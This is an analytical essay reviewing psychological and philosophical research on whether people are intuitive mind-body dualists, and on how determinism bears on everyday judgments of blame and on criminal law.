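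Students were faster and more accurate when "body" was paired with "object" than with "stuff", but the choice of label made no difference for "mind". In later experiments that used "solid" and "airy" instead, people responded better to "mind" when it was paired with "airy". This held even for people who explicitly rejected dualism.

The results show an association, but they don't show that people believe minds lie outside physics, since air, water and mud are all physical. The pattern may also have more to do with abstract words than with minds, because "inflation" and "Tuesday" don't refer to solid things either. Berent and Sansiveri could check this by adding a category of abstract words unrelated to minds. The task also doesn't test beliefs about causes, so it can't show that people think of a mind as something non-physical that moves a body.

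### Evidence that dualism is learned

Barlev and Shtulman (2021), in *Minds, bodies, spirits, and gods*, conclude that widespread belief in bodiless beings doesn't show that people are natural dualists. On their view, people ordinarily think of a person as a mind and body together, and need help from their culture to think of a mind on its own.

Evidence from children is the most important, because if people are natural dualists, they should think of minds as separable from bodies from an early age. Shtulman reports that young children are as likely to say that God eats and grows as that God thinks and talks. They usually draw an ordinary man when asked to draw God, whereas adolescents draw something like a cross or a beam of light. Children also tend to say that all of a person's abilities, mental and physical, stop at death.

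Shtulman and colleagues compared Hindu and Muslim children in India, who hear about both Ganesha, whom Hindus depict with a body, and Allah, whom Muslims do not depict. Children of every age attributed human properties to Ganesha, but their ideas about Allah changed. Younger Hindu children attributed nearly as many human properties to Allah as to Ganesha, while older Muslim children attributed far fewer to Allah, and mostly mental ones. If children started out thinking of gods as bodiless, their ideas about Ganesha should have changed most as they learned.

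Adults seem to keep the earlier idea even after they learn a new one. Barlev, Mermelstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Embodied God*, found that earlier ideas interfered with Christians' beliefs about God, the Holy Spirit and Jesus. In related experiments, believers were slower and less accurate at judging that God can occupy the space inside a boulder than the space inside a church. Both statements are orthodox, but only a God without a body could fit inside a boulder. The believers accepted that God has no body but still reasoned as if God had one. This is close to the reverse of Berent and Sansiveri's result, in which participants who rejected dualism still associated minds with air.

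Beliefs about death are just as mixed. *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs* reports that people in six populations, including several non-Western societies, were more likely to expect knowledge and desires to continue after death than bodily states such as hunger. But in every population, most participants gave mostly non-dualist answers. The two findings are compatible. If 20% of people say that love survives death and 10% say that hunger does, the sample shows a dualist pattern even though 80% think that love ends. In the 24-country experiment, the pattern also appeared widely, but in most countries the most common answer was that everything stops.

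The wording of the question also affects people's answers. *Does the body survive death* compared people in the United States and Vanuatu after they heard stories with or without a religious theme. Americans expected mental processes to continue more than biological ones after either story, but people in Vanuatu expected the opposite after the religious one. Hodge (2008) objects more generally to the claim that everyone intuitively follows Descartes, because people usually picture the dead with bodies, as in the *Odyssey*, where the dead can drink.

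Not all the cross-cultural evidence suggests that dualism is learned. In Fiji, Chudek (2014) found that people with more Western education gave fewer dualist interpretations, and that a model in which dualism appears early and everywhere fitted the data better than one in which it spreads with Western culture. These findings count against a Western origin, but they leave open whether Fijians learn dualism from their own traditions.

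In *How to tell a dualist?* (Cognitive Science Society), Berent replies to the critics that dualism is only one of several tendencies, and another can outweigh it. Everyone likes coffee to be cheap and to taste good, but some people care more about price. Similarly, people may tend both to see the mind as separate from the body and to believe that each person has an innate essence located in the body. Berent found some support for this. People thought that knowing the difference between living and non-living things was more likely to survive death than knowing the difference between Paris and London, as they should if they expect a person's innate essence to survive.

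That makes Berent's theory more realistic but also harder to test. If a dualist answer supports dualism and a physicalist answer shows that essentialism was stronger, no answer counts against the theory unless Berent can predict which tendency will be stronger. Overall, the evidence supports a modest and widespread tendency to treat thoughts as less bodily than other traits, but not the claim that people everywhere start with two ontologies and put the mind outside physics.

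### From uncaused causers to blame

Greene and Cohen need dualism less than they need the idea that minds are uncaused causers. Their explanation of the free will problem goes like this:

1. People intuitively see a mind as something that starts events without earlier physical causes making it do so.
2. To blame or praise something, a person must first see it as having a mind. We don't resent rain for ruining a picnic, but we do resent someone who turns a hose on it.
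3. When people see something as a physical system that follows deterministic laws, they stop seeing an uncaused causer, and so they stop seeing a mind.
4. People described as physical systems therefore seem no more blameworthy than bricks.
5. But when we look at the same people through folk psychology, we can't help blaming them. Neither system gives way, so no answer to the free will problem ever feels satisfying.

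Greene and Cohen add that being an uncaused causer is necessary but not sufficient for blame, so they don't claim that people blame everything that seems to move by itself.

The paper's first step conflates three different ideas: that an agent moves without a visible push, that it has no *physical* cause, and that it has no sufficient cause of any kind. Heider and Simmel's triangles show only that people see minds in things that move without a push. Folk psychology also includes causes of mental states. People think that insults cause anger and that advertisements cause desires. The Sally–Anne test depends on such a cause, since Sally thinks the marble is in the basket because she put it there. If people thought her mind had no causes of any kind, they would have no reason to expect her to look in the basket.

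Greene and Cohen could reply that people think causes influence a mind but don't determine what it does. On this view, Sally will probably look in the basket, but she could always choose not to. This is a more plausible account of what people believe, and it still conflicts with determinism. But it is a claim about choices, and beliefs may work differently, since nobody seems free to believe that the marble is on the moon.

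Greene and Cohen imagine Mr Puppet, a man whom scientists have designed to commit a murder. They selected his genes, picked a mother who would let him cry for hours, and told his teachers and friends what to say to him. Their methods work 95% of the time. Mr Puppet is as rational as any other murderer, but most readers will feel that he isn't fully responsible. Greene and Cohen argue that nobody else controls their genes or upbringing either, so everybody is in Mr Puppet's position.

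The story is a poor test of a conflict between folk psychology and folk physics, because it contains hardly any physics. Apart from the genes, the scientists control Mr Puppet through his mother, his friends and his enemies, and folk psychology easily handles influences like these. Readers may excuse him because other people used him. Greene and Cohen say that the scientists' intentions are irrelevant, but a reader who blames the scientists may blame Mr Puppet less. An experiment could compare how readers judge Mr Puppet with how they judge a man who had the same genes and upbringing by chance.

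Fileva and Tresan (2015), in *Will Retributivism Die and Will Neuroscience Kill It?*, argue that a believer in free will can reject the starting assumption that genes and environment could completely control Mr Puppet. Greene and Cohen admit that the scientists sometimes fail but imply that every failure is due to the scientists' mistakes, which assumes the determinism in dispute. Fileva and Tresan also say that a defender of free will needn't believe in a little person inside the head who directs the brain. If they are right, showing that no such person exists does not undermine free will.

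### What people say about determinism

Experiments on ordinary judgments test the steps more directly. Fileva and Tresan describe a 2005 study in which Eddy Nahmias and colleagues asked students whether people would be responsible for acts such as murder in a deterministic universe. A majority said yes, although the students did not think our own universe is deterministic. If assuming determinism stopped people from thinking of others as having minds, we would expect most of the students to have said no.

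Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe got a different answer in 2007 by asking a more abstract question. They described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every decision. When they asked whether anyone there could be fully responsible for their actions, 86% of participants said no. But when they asked about a particular man who murders his family, most said he was responsible. More than 90% also thought our universe is more like one in which earlier events completely cause everything except human decisions. This last result is the best evidence for the uncaused-causer claim, though it shows only that people think decisions could have gone otherwise, not that they think decisions are non-physical.

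Greene and Cohen could cite the reversal as support. They predict that people will rely less on folk physics when someone stresses the morally important details, as the description of a murdered family does. Fileva and Tresan suggest a simpler explanation, that people think determinism rules out responsibility but can't accept the consequence when they imagine a real murder. Their explanation assumes strong feelings about murder but no separate system for minds.

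In a further experiment, Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran (2007) told some people that a person's decisions are completely caused by thoughts, desires and plans, and others that they are completely caused by chemical reactions and neural processes. The decisions were equally determined in both versions, but people given the psychological version were more willing to hold the person responsible. This supports Greene and Cohen's claim that a vivid physical description weakens blame, but counts against their explanation that blame requires an uncaused mind. If it did, the psychological version should have weakened blame just as much.

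Nahmias and Dylan Murray later found that many people who say determinism rules out responsibility misunderstand it to mean that what a person wants and decides has no effect on what the person does. That would remove responsibility, but determinism doesn't imply it. A deterministic chess computer still makes its move because of its calculation. So people may object to neural descriptions because they seem to leave out the person's reasons, not because they include causes.

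### What the law requires

Stephen Morse, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, draws a similar distinction in *Determinism and the Death of Folk Psychology* (2008). He argues that no legal rule uses free will in the libertarian sense as a test. The law treats people as folk psychology does, as creatures who act on beliefs, desires and intentions. It excuses them if they did not act at all, if they lacked the general capacity for rationality, or if someone forced a terrible choice on them. If a stronger person seizes your arm and drives it into a bystander's head, you aren't to blame, because your intentions had no part in the movement. If you throw the punch yourself, the fact that your intention had causes doesn't by itself excuse you.

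Greene and Cohen accept this as an account of the law as written, but dispute that it captures what people care about. Jurors ask whether it was really *him*, or his upbringing, or his brain, as if there were a person apart from all of these. Greene and Cohen quote an expert on violence who compares the will to a composer and the brain to an orchestra that may play badly. They think the law keeps its authority only while it matches people's sense of justice. If neuroscience changes that sense, they expect support to shift from retribution, which punishes people simply because they deserve it, to punishment that protects the public.

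Given Morse's distinction, jurors who ask "Was it him or his brain?" may instead be asking, clumsily, whether the man's reasons guided what he did. A tumour that causes seizures and a habit of careful planning both involve the brain, but only the planning expresses what he wants. If this reading is right, people could learn everything about neurons and still blame one another, as long as they understood that neurons carry out the reasoning. Greene and Cohen's forecast depends on people concluding that neurons cause actions in place of reasons.

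They also answer the worry that nobody could live without blame. According to physics, space is curved, but people still shop for groceries as if it were flat, and use the correct theory only when planning a space launch. Similarly, we might go on resenting our neighbours while designing criminal law without resentment. But if people can do this, they can choose which way of thinking to apply and use one to correct the other, which makes it less likely that the two systems are "incapable of negotiation".

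### Two ways of thinking and one world

Even if people had two systems with two ontologies, it wouldn't follow that the world contains two kinds of thing. Astronomers once had separate names for the morning star and the evening star, and both turned out to be Venus. Greene and Cohen are materialists. They think that people have two ontologies and that the world matches only one of them.

Berent extends the point to consciousness in *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology*. The hard problem is to explain why brain activity feels like anything. Many philosophers take the apparent gap between brain and experience as a sign that the two really differ. Berent suggests that the gap may come from the way people think, in which case we would sense a gap even if the two did not differ.

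The suggestion removes one reason for believing in dualism, but it isn't evidence that dualism is false. People also evolved ways of recognizing faces, and faces are real. Whether minds are physical depends on other evidence. For example, damage to a small part of HM's brain took away his ability to form lasting memories.
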